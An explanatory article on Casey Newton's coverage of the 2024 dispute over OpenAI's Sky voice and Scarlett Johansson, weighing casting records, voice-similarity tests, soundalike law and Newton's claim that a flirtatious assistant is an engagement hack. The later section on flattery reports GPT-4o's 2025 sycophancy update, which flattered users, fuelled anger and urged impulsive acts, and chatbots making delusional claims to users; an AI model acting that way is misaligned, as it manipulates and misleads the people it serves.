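# Casey Newton on the Scarlett Johansson voice dispute and the GPT-4o launch

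## The GPT-4o demo, the Sky voice and Newton's coverage

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, demonstrated GPT-4o, an AI model that could hold a spoken conversation in a warm, joking female voice named Sky. A week later the actress Scarlett Johansson said that the voice sounded like hers, and that she had turned down an offer from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to voice ChatGPT. By then OpenAI had announced that it would stop using Sky. In his Platformer column of 20 May, *OpenAI loses its voice*, the technology journalist Casey Newton argued that OpenAI had asked Johansson, been refused, and gone ahead with the closest match it could get. He thought this was typical of how the company had behaved since Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, putting winning ahead of its public-spirited founding aims. The matter seemed urgent to him because OpenAI's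 technology was about to become part of Microsoft's and Apple's devices.

Newton founded Platformer, a newsletter on technology and democracy, in 2020. He also hosts Hard Fork, a weekly New York Times podcast, with Times technology columnist Kevin Roose. He covered the Sky voice dispute in both.

### What was new in the voice

OpenAI had added a voice mode to ChatGPT in September 2023, before GPT-4o. According to the technology writer Om Malik (2024), it worked in three steps. One model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third, simpler model turned the reply into audio.

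This design had two drawbacks. Each model could start only after the previous one had finished, so an answer took an average of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Transcription also removed laughter, sarcasm and nervousness, and the model that composed the reply received and produced only text.

Hard Fork listeners had heard much the same faults a week before the demo, when Newton talked on air with Turing, an AI companion of Roose's. In The New York Times' *OpenAI’s Flirty New Assistant, Google Guts the Web and We Play HatGPT* (2024), the transcript of the 17 May episode, Roose recalled that Turing had taken three to five seconds to answer each time, a lag the show had edited down. The hosts also agreed that Turing had handled emotion and sarcasm badly and could not tell their voices apart.

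Mark Chen, then OpenAI's head of frontiers research, explained in Axios' *ChatGPT's new voice welcomes interruptions* (2024) that the company had trained GPT-4o as a single model to take in speech and produce speech. That made replies faster, he said, "and also the emotion doesn't get lost in this pipeline." GPT-4o responded in 232 milliseconds at best and 320 on average, about the pace of human conversation, according to OpenAI figures reproduced in Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o / ChatGPT-4o* (2024). The average was roughly a seventeenth of the wait with the older voice mode running on GPT-4.

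The advance was smaller in other respects. In *GPT-4o, a new version of LLM and more thoughts on slop*, the programmer Simon Willison (simonw, 2024) was very impressed by the audio demos but did not think the model was a huge leap over GPT-4 in intelligence. ChatGPT users would mostly notice the change in the model's manner.

OpenAI demonstrated that manner in a livestream that Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2024) timed at 25 minutes. Among the highlights Axios described, ChatGPT sang and read a bedtime story with mounting drama, then read it again as a robot. When Chen asked for help with his nerves and then panted into the phone, the voice told him that he was not a vacuum cleaner. In another clip, which Newton and Roose played on Hard Fork, an employee asked whether he looked presentable for a job interview and put on a bucket hat, and the voice laughed and called it "quite a statement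 piece." The hosts attributed the effect to filler words such as "um", hesitations, and changes of pace and pitch. Newton also thought the voice sounded flirtatious, which he did not like.

Newton was careful not to conclude too much from the demo. He told listeners that he had asked to try the new voice mode but had not yet received access, and that OpenAI had used a wired connection for its phone to keep the responses fast. OpenAI released GPT-4o's text and image features to some customers immediately but promised the voice mode only to paying subscribers "in the coming weeks," so almost everyone who judged it in May 2024 was relying on video clips.

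Sky predated the GPT-4o demo. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) lists it among five voices released on 25 September 2023, along with Breeze, Cove, Ember and Juniper. OpenAI said that each voice came from a professional actor, and that Sky's was not Johansson. The demo used the same actor's voice with a new model, but the performance may have changed, since the actors had done further work for GPT-4o's voice features. That may partly explain why a voice nearly eight months old suddenly drew so many comparisons. The older voice mode could only read text aloud, while the new one could laugh, hesitate and tease.

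The comparisons were with *Her*, Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a lonely man, Theodore (Joaquin Phoenix), who falls in love with his virtual assistant, Samantha (voiced by Johansson). Samantha eventually reveals that she has hundreds of other companions, then departs with the other AIs and leaves him alone. Roose (2024) opened *Artificial intelligence's 'Her' era has just arrived* with a summary of this plot and remarked that he might as well be describing OpenAI's event.

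### The order of events

Most of the exact dates come from OpenAI, which published its account of the casting on 19 May 2024. It added Altman's approaches to Johansson on 22 May, so Newton did not have that addition when he wrote his column of 20 May.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2023 | Altman speaks with Johansson and her team about voicing ChatGPT |
| About 18 September 2023 | Johansson declines through her agent |
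| 25 September 2023 | OpenAI releases five ChatGPT voices, Sky among them |
| 10 or 11 May 2024 | Altman asks Johansson, through her representatives, to reconsider |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI demonstrates GPT-4o with Sky; Altman posts the word "her" on X |
| 14 May 2024 | Google opens its annual developer conference, I/O |
| 15 May 2024 | OpenAI begins talks with Johansson's team about her concerns |
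| 19–20 May 2024 | OpenAI announces that it is pausing Sky |
| 20 May 2024 | Johansson issues her statement; Altman replies; Newton's column appears |
| 22 May 2024 | OpenAI adds the dates of Altman's approaches to its account |

The pause has two dates because of US time zones. NPR's Bobby Allyn, in Michigan Public's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024), placed the announcement just before midnight Pacific time on Sunday 19 May. VentureBeat (2024) timed it at 2:33 am Eastern on Monday, or 11:33 pm on Sunday in California. OpenAI had not yet released the new voice mode, so ChatGPT users lost Sky from the older voice mode that night.

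Johansson and OpenAI disagree about when Altman approached her a second time. She put it two days before the demo, which would be 11 May, and OpenAI put it on 10 May. Their disagreement about the purpose of the approach matters more. Johansson recalled that Altman had wanted her in September to voice the system itself and that in May he asked her to reconsider, but before they could connect, "the system was out there." OpenAI said he had offered her a place as a sixth voice alongside the existing five, and that in May he was telling her about the upcoming launch and asking whether she might join later as an additional voice. By her account, OpenAI launched while it was still seeking her consent, whereas by OpenAI's, the launch never depended on her answer. Newton had only Johansson's version when he wrote that Altman had "released the product before finishing the negotiations."

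"Negotiations" is a strong word for what either side describes. Newton also wrote that Altman had been negotiating with Johansson for the better part of a year, but both accounts contain only two approaches, eight months apart, with a refusal after the first and no contact in between. The second did leave her very little time, since by OpenAI's own dating Altman got back in touch on 10 May, the day the company publicly announced the event.

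Newton thought OpenAI had hurried because it was determined to show up Google, whose conference began the day after the demo. Google did present its own talking assistant, Project Astra, on 14 May, and Allyn found it far less playful. The dates fit Newton's reading, though they don't prove it.

### When Altman posted "her"

Accounts differ on when Altman published his one-word post. Javier Lacort's *The OpenAI Crisis Six Months Later* places it hours before the demo, VentureBeat places it during the event, and Allyn places it after the announcement.

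Allyn appears to be right that the post came after the demo. A screenshot of the post on Know Your Meme shows the time as 1:45 pm, 13 May 2024, without a time zone. A preview in VentureBeat (2024) said the presentation would start at 10 am Pacific, or 1 pm Eastern, and TechRadar's *How to watch today’s big OpenAI launch* (2024) reported in an update marked 1:30 pm Eastern that the stream had finished, which fits the running time of 25 minutes. The post therefore came at least 15 minutes after the end if the screenshot shows Eastern time, and later still if it shows a US time zone further west. The post could have come before the demo only if the screenshot was taken overseas, and Allyn's account counts against that.

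Altman's post cannot have primed the livestream audience to hear Johansson, because they had already heard Sky. It endorsed a comparison that viewers were making on their own. But Altman had given hints beforehand. According to VentureBeat, he had liked a post from someone who was watching *Her* to prepare for the event, and Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2023, the month of Sky's release, he had named it as his favourite science fiction film.

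### Johansson's statement

In her statement of 20 May, Johansson wrote that Altman had told her in September that her voice would be "comforting to people" and could help consumers feel at ease with AI, and that she had declined for personal reasons. She was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" when she heard the demo, she wrote, that he would pursue a voice "so eerily similar to mine." She thought his post of "her" insinuated that the similarity was intentional.

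Johansson called Sky the "newest system", as though it had arrived with GPT-4o, but it had been in ChatGPT since the week after her refusal. The mistake is understandable, since the demo brought the voice to her attention, but it gave readers the impression that OpenAI had spent the months after her refusal making a substitute. Newton correctly dated Sky to September and added that users had noticed the resemblance then.

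Johansson mainly asked for information, and did not demand money or announce a lawsuit. Her lawyers had sent two letters asking Altman and OpenAI to explain "the exact process by which they created the 'Sky' voice", and she said the letters led OpenAI to reluctantly agree to take the voice down. She also called for transparency and "the passage of appropriate legislation" to protect individual rights, writing that everyone was grappling with deepfakes and the protection of their own likeness.

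Altman replied the same day, saying that Sky's voice was not Johansson's and "was never intended to resemble hers", and that OpenAI had cast the actress behind it before approaching Johansson. He apologised only for not communicating better.

### Newton's pieces on the episode

Newton's first piece was a Platformer column about the demo. Its subtitle, given in Platformer's index of OpenAI stories, describes a forthcoming voice assistant that "laughs, flirts, helps" and that "draws a sharp distinction with Google." The column was probably titled "ChatGPT Gets an Emotional Upgrade", since an article of that name is listed next to Roose's column in The New York Times' show notes for the 17 May Hard Fork episode, *OpenAI's Flirty New Assistant + Google Guts the Web + We Play HatGPT*.

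In that episode, his second piece, Newton gave his early view of the demo in detail. Johansson had not yet spoken publicly, and her name came up only as the voice of Samantha. Newton spent most of the OpenAI segment on the assistant's personality and on Google's opposite choice, an assistant that is plainly a computer. Towards the end, he and Roose discussed the departures of two leading safety researchers, and Newton remarked that OpenAI looked "more and more like a regular tech company." So he doubted the company's direction before he knew about its dealings with Johansson.

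The third piece, "OpenAI loses its voice", centred on those dealings. Platformer published it on 20 May, the day of Johansson's statement. It is the fullest version of Newton's argument and the only one of the four pieces to set out all of it in writing. Newton called the demonstration "one of the most impressive tech demos I've seen." He relied on Johansson's statement for his account of her private contacts with Altman. OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment, but he reported the denials it had made elsewhere. He then compared the dispute with the safety departures and suggested that the departures might be the more important news of the week.

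The fourth was the next Hard Fork episode, on 24 May. According to its description in The New York Times, OpenAI wanted Johansson as a voice of GPT-4o and she said no, "but something got lost in translation." That is much milder than the column, although show descriptions are written to tease. Newton's next columns on OpenAI moved away from the voice. Their subtitles refer to new reporting on "who knew what and when", the question of what OpenAI's conflict of interest policy is, and a group of current and former employees who called the company reckless.

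## Newton's objection to an assistant that flirts

Designers can make an assistant more useful, for instance by making it faster or more accurate, and they can also make it seem fond of the user. The two overlap, since a friendly tutor may keep a child working at a maths problem for longer, but a rough test that often separates them is whether the help would get worse without the affection. On the 17 May 2024 episode of Hard Fork, Newton applied something like this test to the new voice mode and concluded that much of what had impressed people in the demo was affection.

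### The "engagement hack"

Newton agreed with Roose that the filler words and the range of the voice made ChatGPT seem more human, but denied that they made it a better assistant. In his view, an "um" or a squeal of delight adds nothing to an answer. He argued that these features work on users' emotions, and that their purpose is to trick people into believing the product likes them, so that they feel drawn to it and use it more. "This is an engagement hack," he said, according to The New York Times' transcript.

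The claim about usefulness is a little too sweeping. Vocal range matters a lot when ChatGPT reads a bedtime story, as it did in the demo, but much less for the kind of question Roose expected to ask, such as how long food keeps in the fridge.

Newton did not give enough support for inferring the flirting's purpose from its effect. There were some hints of intent. Roose mentioned an OpenAI employee who had posted that everyone was going to fall in love with the assistant, and Altman's post had invited the comparison with *Her*. But wanting to charm people is not quite the same as planning to raise usage, and neither host had evidence of such a plan.

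Newton's main example was the job-interview clip. When the employee, Rocky, said the interview was at OpenAI, the assistant pretended it had barely heard of the company, then laughed and said it was kidding. It told him he seemed to have been coding all night, which might help, and suggested he run a hand through his hair or play up the "mad genius" look. It said his enthusiasm would shine through, and warned that his bucket hat would make him stand out, but perhaps not in the way he hoped.

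Apart from the laughter and the cries of "Oh, Rocky", the assistant gave Rocky two sound pieces of advice, which were to tidy his hair and leave the hat at home. Its line about his enthusiasm was a compliment with very little substance. The clip therefore supports Newton's complaint about the delivery, though what the assistant said was fairly candid. Newton also objected to OpenAI's idea of who the user was. The giggling and the interest in Rocky's appearance struck him as "a generic straight guy fantasy of what a personal assistant is like."

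Newton did not share all of Roose's unease about the film. He pointed out that the assistants in *Her* are sentient, whereas ChatGPT only predicts what to say, however well it does so. He expected to be charmed by it anyway. The distinction helps his argument, because an assistant that really liked its users would not be tricking them by flirting.

### Google's choice and Altman's earlier remark

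Newton contrasted OpenAI's assistant with Google's, which he said had no persona and did not pretend to be a person. He traced this restraint to an episode a couple of years earlier, when a Google engineer became convinced that he was talking to something sentient and caused a stir. Google had backed away from anything like that, while OpenAI had "leaned all the way in." The contrast shows that the warmth of OpenAI's assistant was optional, but whether a plainer assistant is better for people is a separate and harder question.

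Newton also thought that OpenAI had changed its mind. When he and Roose interviewed Altman in November 2023, Newton asked about AI girlfriends and boyfriends. He recalled on the podcast that Altman was dismissive and said OpenAI did not want to build them and would leave them to others. In his 20 May column for Platformer, Newton wrote that Altman had said the company would not pursue AI tools "that doubled as romantic companions". Newton called the demo's "aggressive flirting" unsettling and "seemingly at odds" with that statement.

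Both versions are Newton's paraphrase of a spoken answer, and "seemingly" is the right word. He conceded on the podcast that nothing OpenAI had shown was an AI girlfriend or boyfriend. An assistant can flirt without offering a romance, so OpenAI may have kept to the literal meaning of what Altman said, though its choice is harder to defend as consistent with the spirit of his answer, given the film he invoked. Newton wanted to ask what had changed inside the company, but OpenAI did not take his questions that week.

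### Roose's case for natural speech

Roose acknowledged that the voice could be an engagement hack, but he thought it would also make new uses possible. He said companies had made little use of AI voices in customer service because callers could tell they were talking to a robot that responded with a slight delay, and found it off-putting. He also expected the new voice mode to be good for tutoring, and planned to set a button on his iPhone to open it instead of Siri.

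The two views conflict less than the exchange suggests. Roose's case rests largely on speed, while Newton was complaining about giggles and gasps, and OpenAI could have shipped a faster assistant without them. According to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026), the company described its later voice models as more human because users could interrupt naturally and could pause without being cut off. Neither improvement requires the assistant to seem fond of the user. Some real disagreement remains, because a quick but flat voice might still put callers off, in which case a little warmth would be useful by Newton's own standard.

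In the 31 May episode of Hard Fork (2024), Newton said that OpenAI had given him access to the product in the middle of the Johansson dispute. Sky was gone by then, so he used Ember, which he described as a more stereotypically male voice. The speed impressed him immediately. Through his phone's camera, ChatGPT mistook his Shure podcast microphone for a Blue Yeti but identified his headphones correctly. He used it for about 40 minutes before leaving town, and returned to find that OpenAI had withdrawn his access for "safety reasons." He said he had tried nothing dangerous and that the company did not tell him what the concern was.

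Newton was sorry to lose it, and joked that he had already become addicted. He mostly liked how quickly it responded, and he did not describe its voice as flirting. That is closer to Roose's account of the appeal than to his own, though forty minutes is too little to prove much either way.

By October 2024, OpenAI had released the new voice mode as Advanced Voice Mode. Phang, Lampe and colleagues began collecting conversations from it that month for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

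### Whether a warmer voice keeps people talking

The closest thing to a test of the engagement hack is a randomised trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a "neutral" voice with a professional manner, or an "engaging" voice instructed to be more responsive and expressive. They also gave some participants a personal topic each day and others an impersonal one, and let the rest talk about anything. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished, about 109 in each of the nine groups.

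The last three columns below give the estimated difference from the text group after four weeks, comparing people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time each day.

| Group | Minutes per day | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | – | – | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

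The time people spent using ChatGPT gives Newton some support. People with the engaging voice used it for about 42 per cent longer than people with text, and Phang and colleagues found that the engaging voice with no set task was the most common condition among the heaviest users. But people with the neutral voice showed about two-thirds of the same increase, so speech itself accounts for more of the difference than warmth does. Part of the effect of speech may be that talking takes longer than reading.

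The other columns are only weak evidence against Newton's objection. Both voices did slightly better than text, but the differences are very small on scales of four or five points. The comparison also holds use equal, which removes the effect Newton worried about, that affection makes people use the product more. If a warm voice lengthens conversations and long conversations do harm, that harm would not show up in these columns.

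The trial could not settle whether long conversations do harm. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But the trial did not assign how long each person used ChatGPT, so a bad week could have made someone both lonelier and more talkative. In AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, Fang left open whether loneliness increases use or use increases loneliness. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness over the month might be partly due to the season.

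Two further results complicate the contrast with Google. Among heavy ChatGPT users, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was, so a businesslike manner did not protect them. People assigned a voice of the opposite gender to their own were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the trial. This second finding is consistent with Newton's remark about a straight man's fantasy, and the trial assigned voices at random, but the finding comes from an exploratory analysis of many traits and needs to be replicated.

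Phang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over almost 400,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs of emotion such as pet names or requests for support. Most of these signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text, whereas in the trial, text conversations were the more emotional. The most likely explanation is that people outside the trial choose how to talk to ChatGPT, and those with something personal to say may pick voice, while those who want a document edited type. The older, flatter voice mode also produced slightly more of these signs than the new one. The researchers suggested that users might not yet have got used to the new mode, but the result fits poorly with any theory that blames the assistant's giggling for emotional use.

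Among roughly 6,000 heavy users of the new voice mode, most showed almost none of the signs of attachment, while a small minority showed them in more than half of their conversations.

Newton reported on this research in March 2025, in Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*. He relayed a warning from OpenAI's Jason Phang that the results were preliminary correlations, and noted that voice had done better than text at moderate use. His own reading, that lonely people seek out bots, is plausible but goes further than the data. He thought chatbots should still be a net positive in many people's lives, and described ChatGPT as "more of a productivity tool than a boon companion". He reserved his sharper criticism for apps such as Replika that court lonely users and charge them for a fuller relationship. In 2023, in Platformer's *The synthetic social network is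 coming*, he had imagined that a kind synthetic companion might mean a great deal to isolated people. His objection in May 2024 was therefore to a general-purpose assistant using warmth to win attention, not to warmth itself.

### Flattery without a voice

The clearest harm from GPT-4o's manner came through its words. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later and listed emotional over-reliance among the risks. Users had meanwhile baited the model for amusement. The Decoder reported that one user asked whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live.

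Josh Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had explained the mechanism on Hard Fork eleven months earlier, in the episode where Newton described losing his access. Developers train a model to give more of the responses that people like, and people like agreement. Batson's team had found a pattern inside Anthropic's model Claude that was active during gushing praise, and had artificially turned it up. When a user then claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses", the altered version called it a genius idea, though Claude would normally have said that the phrase had a long history. OpenAI first explained its own failure in a similar way, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025): "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

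This is close to what Newton had feared, except that OpenAI said it had not intended the flattery, whereas it gave the voice its laugh on purpose. A company that rewards whatever pleases users today can end up with an engagement hack that nobody designed.

Flattering text is also more dangerous than a flirtatious voice, because it changes the advice. The voice in the demo giggled at Rocky but still told him the hat was a mistake, while the April model might have praised it. In *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* (Platformer, August 2025), Newton cited a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. His account of these cases does not involve the sound of a voice.

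It is also absent from what he wrote about users' grief that month, after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 without warning. One user wrote that the old model had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human." Newton had expected to be as susceptible as anyone, but wrote that he had never grown attached to it and disliked its formulaic prose. OpenAI restored the model within days. He advised AI companies to give people several months' notice before removing a model.

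OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had taken on the qualities people missed (OpenAI, 2026). Keegan, in *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the company also retired GPT-4o because it had not managed to contain the model's potentially dangerous effects and wanted users on safer models. By then, a California judge had combined 13 lawsuits alleging harm from ChatGPT into a single case. In the subtitle of Newton's column on the retirement, *Why GPT-4o had to go*, Platformer called GPT-4o OpenAI's "most dangerous model" and said that the tensions it exposed remained as tricky as ever. Newton discloses in his columns that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

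In the retirement announcement, OpenAI pointed users to settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and said it was still working towards a version of ChatGPT for over-18s that would treat "adults like adults". It did not say whether that version would include romantic companions, which, by Newton's account, Altman had once been content to leave to others.

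## Did OpenAI copy Johansson's voice?

People who said in May 2024 that OpenAI had copied Johansson's voice could have meant different things. OpenAI might have made a voice clone, a synthetic voice built from recordings of Johansson. It might have made Sky a deliberate soundalike by picking another actress because she sounded like Johansson, or by directing an actress to sound like her. Or it might have picked an actress for other reasons and ended up with a chance resemblance. Whatever Sky's origin, OpenAI might also have noticed the resemblance later and taken advantage of it.

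Evidence that rules out one of these may not rule out the others. If a different actress recorded Sky, the voice was not a clone of Johansson's, but OpenAI could still have chosen that actress because she sounded like Johansson. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *'Sky' Speaks!*, distinguished an intended resemblance from an incidental one, and thought OpenAI's use of the film in its publicity might cause the company trouble in either case.

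### Newton's argument

In his column of 20 May, Newton relied on four premises:

1. Altman asked Johansson to lend her voice to ChatGPT.
2. She declined.
3. Sky sounded uncannily like her.
4. Altman pointed to the film by posting its title, while he was still trying to change her mind.

Newton concluded that there had never been "any legitimate confusion" about what was going on. He wrote in Platformer that OpenAI had gone ahead with "a voice as similar to hers as it could get."

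That is an accusation of deliberately making a soundalike. Further down, Newton wrote that OpenAI had decided to "usurp her voice" and had demonstrated "a Johansson voice clone", but a paragraph later he called it the "not-Johansson" voice. He was probably using "clone" loosely. But readers of a column about an AI company would probably take the word literally, and he offered no evidence that OpenAI had used Johansson's recordings.

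All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false. Producing a similar voice after Johansson refused would look damning, but if the voice already existed when Altman asked her, her refusal had no bearing on how OpenAI chose it. Altman said in his reply the same day that OpenAI had cast the voice actor before approaching Johansson. Newton's column does not mention this, though it reports earlier denials from Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and from Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour.

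He also wrote that OpenAI had held the demo "against Johansson's explicit wishes". Both sides say she had declined to voice ChatGPT herself, but neither says she objected to Sky before the demo. The phrase is therefore accurate only if Sky was in some sense her voice, which is the point in dispute.

### When OpenAI chose the voice

OpenAI dates its call for actors to 10 May 2023, four months before Altman first spoke to Johansson. More than 400 voice and screen actors applied in under a week. Each recorded a script of ChatGPT responses on subjects such as mindfulness and travel plans. Independent casting directors chose 14, narrowed the list further and presented their favourites to an internal OpenAI team, which picked five. The actors recorded in San Francisco in June and July.

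If these dates are right, OpenAI did not go looking for a substitute after Johansson turned it down. The actress behind Sky had finished those recording sessions by the end of July, so OpenAI already had the voice it released after the refusal.

OpenAI wrote this account in its own defence, after Johansson's lawyers had sent their letters. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024), published on 22 May, provided better evidence. It drew on documents that OpenAI supplied, interviews with people involved in the casting, and the actress's agent, who spoke anonymously to protect her client's safety. It reported that OpenAI had hired the actress in June 2023. The casting flier had asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45, with voices that were "warm, engaging [and] charismatic," a description that would suit many people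 besides Johansson.

The newspaper's journalists also reviewed brief recordings of the actress's first voice test and found that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. This is the most useful evidence in the report because the journalists could compare the voices themselves. If she already sounded like Sky at her test, OpenAI did not need Johansson's recordings. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Shows Records and Plays Recordings for Washington Post* (2024) treated the report as clearing OpenAI of lying about the actress, and its writer admitted to earlier suspicions.

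The agent's testimony is weaker. She said the actress had confirmed that OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. This account is second-hand, and the actress had some interest in defending Sky because OpenAI pays its voice actors for as long as it uses their voices. Even if the account is entirely true, the actress knew only what OpenAI told her, not why it chose her over several hundred others.

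The evidence on that question comes almost entirely from OpenAI's executives and staff. Jang told The Washington Post that she had "kept a tight tent" around the project and made Murati the sole decision-maker. She said Altman was on a world tour for much of the casting and was not intimately involved. According to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), Murati said she had not known what Johansson sounded like until people began comparing Johansson's voice with Sky's. If so, she cannot have chosen Sky for the likeness, but nobody outside OpenAI can check what she knew, and other people had drawn up the shortlist. NPR noted that it was still unknown whether Altman had privately told the casting team to use Johansson as inspiration.

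Long before the auditions, Jang had worked with a film director on how ChatGPT should respond to users, including those who asked it to be their girlfriend. They settled on the answer "consider me a cheerleader, not a participant." This counts against a plan to recreate Samantha, because a team trying to reproduce *Her* would probably not have started by ruling out its love story, though it could still have wanted the voice.

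The casting evidence also stops in 2023, but the dispute was about a demonstration in May 2024. OpenAI does not date the actors' further work for GPT-4o, but its account mentions that work after describing the September release, so some or all of it probably followed Johansson's refusal. The voice test cannot show how OpenAI directed the later performance, or why it used Sky for the demo when it had four other voices. According to Newton, users had been remarking on the likeness since September, and Altman was asking Johansson to reconsider in the week of the demo. If anyone at OpenAI did steer towards Johansson, they more plausibly did so in these later decisions than in the casting.

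### How alike the two voices are

Johansson said that her closest friends and news outlets could not tell Sky from her. Jang, who had spent many hours listening to the actress who voiced Sky, told The Washington Post that Sky sounded nothing like Johansson, though both voices were breathy and husky. The Sky actress said in a statement that nobody who knew her closely had ever compared her to Johansson. All three had a stake in the answer, and people hear familiar voices differently from strangers' voices.

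NPR asked a speech lab at Arizona State University to measure how closely Sky's voice resembled Johansson's. The researchers, led by the computer scientist Visar Berisha, had no evident stake in the dispute. They used several AI models built to judge vocal similarity to compare audio of Sky from OpenAI's demos with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than 98 per cent of the others were.

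The researchers also estimated the length of the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nasal passages) that would produce each voice, and got the same length for Sky and Johansson. But Sky's voice was slightly higher in pitch and a little less breathy. It was also more expressive than Johansson's in *Her*, and far more expressive than her ordinary speech. Berisha concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical."

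So Newton was right that Sky sounded like Johansson, and Jang's "nothing like" is hard to defend. But 2 per cent of 600 is 12, so about a dozen actresses were at least as close to Sky as she was. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell closer. A company picking one warm, youthful female voice from a large pool could easily end up with a likeness that close by chance.

The ranking is also weak evidence against Newton's description, "as similar to hers as it could get." If OpenAI had searched its applicants for the voice closest to Johansson's, one might expect her to rank first more consistently. But the closest match among the applicants could still have sounded more like Hathaway.

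The models compared only voices, which leaves out much of what listeners respond to, including the role a voice is playing. Sky played a cheerful AI companion that spoke from a phone, much like Samantha, and that may be why people thought of Johansson and not of Keri Russell. Measurements of this kind also can't show intent, because a voice chosen for its resemblance to Johansson's would sound the same as one that resembled hers by chance.

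Rijul Gupta, chief executive of the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, gave the trade publication IT Brew the results of a second test, which found no match between Sky and Johansson's real voice. He considered it "very unlikely" that OpenAI had cloned her voice, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024). He said his company had trained its software on both real and synthetic speech, which he believed made it more reliable for comparing the two. Gupta was also advertising the software, and the article gives no error rate for it. He conceded that no system is perfect and that "only OpenAI knows" whether it used Johansson's voice in training.

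His result carries weight mainly because it agrees with the voice test and with Berisha's analysis. Together they make a clone very improbable.

### What Altman's post adds

Newton relies least on OpenAI's records when he cites the May approach to Johansson and Altman's one-word post. Altman posted it publicly, and neither side disputes that he had just contacted her representatives again. Siegler noted that a handful of other OpenAI employees had also referred to the film around the launch.

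Altman may have posted the title of *Her* without meaning to refer to Johansson's voice. He had called the film "prophetic" about how people would use chatbots, and he may simply have been celebrating a machine that talks. Newton later gave a similar explanation of the film's appeal in Silicon Valley, where he said many people saw in it "a really good natural user interface."

But the reference is harder to see as innocent because Altman had just approached Johansson for the second time. Even if he meant only the idea of the film, he could have foreseen that people would connect the post with her. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, asked in The Washington Post why OpenAI would contact Johansson two days before the launch if it had used someone else and intended no likeness. OpenAI says it wanted to add her voice later. Siegler thought the company would also have a problem if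 it said it had approached her because Sky reminded people of her, since that would amount to admitting that it knew of the resemblance.

It is unclear what OpenAI gained from the comparison with Johansson. Newton cited an analysis suggesting that revenue from the company's mobile app rose 22 per cent on the day of the demo, but a new model with a striking voice would have drawn customers anyway.

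### Why hiring someone else may not be a defence

In the United States, a company can break the law by imitating a person's voice, even if it uses none of their recordings. The leading case is Midler v. Ford. In the 1980s Ford asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in its advertisements, and when she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court ruled for Midler in 1988, but limited its ruling to deliberate imitation of a distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Tom Waits won a similar case against Frito-Lay in 1990, after it used an impersonator of his gravelly singing in a Doritos commercial. These rulings are part of the law on the right of publicity, a state-law right to control commercial use of one's name, likeness or voice.

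Newton's version of events follows Midler's case almost exactly, with a request, a refusal and then a substitute. But OpenAI had hired its actress before it asked Johansson. Ford had also told its singer to sound like Midler, whereas Sky's actress said she was using "just my natural voice".

Lawyers and industry figures still saw a possible case. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, compared the dispute to Midler's and told The Washington Post that Johansson might have a strong claim. The record companies he represents have their own reasons to want voices protected. Humphrey, more cautious, counted Altman's post and his two approaches to Johansson against OpenAI, but thought a jury would probably have to decide whether people could identify Sky's voice as hers. On that question, both sides could have cited the Arizona State figures, Johansson for the 98 per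 cent and OpenAI for the results on Hathaway and Russell.

A lawsuit would also have given Johansson's lawyers access to OpenAI's internal messages. Siegler thought OpenAI could have lost the case over even a passing private remark about wanting the voices to work as they do in *Her*. That seems too strong, since such a remark might refer to fast, natural conversation, though it would still have been awkward for the company.

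Some critics saw little moral difference between cloning a voice and using a soundalike. CASMI's *OpenAI's Misstep with Scarlett Johansson's Voice*, a commentary from a centre at Northwestern University, held that finding an actor to mimic a distinctive voice and training a model on the result would be "equally problematic", though it called the legal issues "ambiguous". This is persuasive about deliberate mimicry, but much less so about an actress who merely happens to sound like a star. If the resemblance alone made it wrong to hire her, she would lose work because of someone else's fame.

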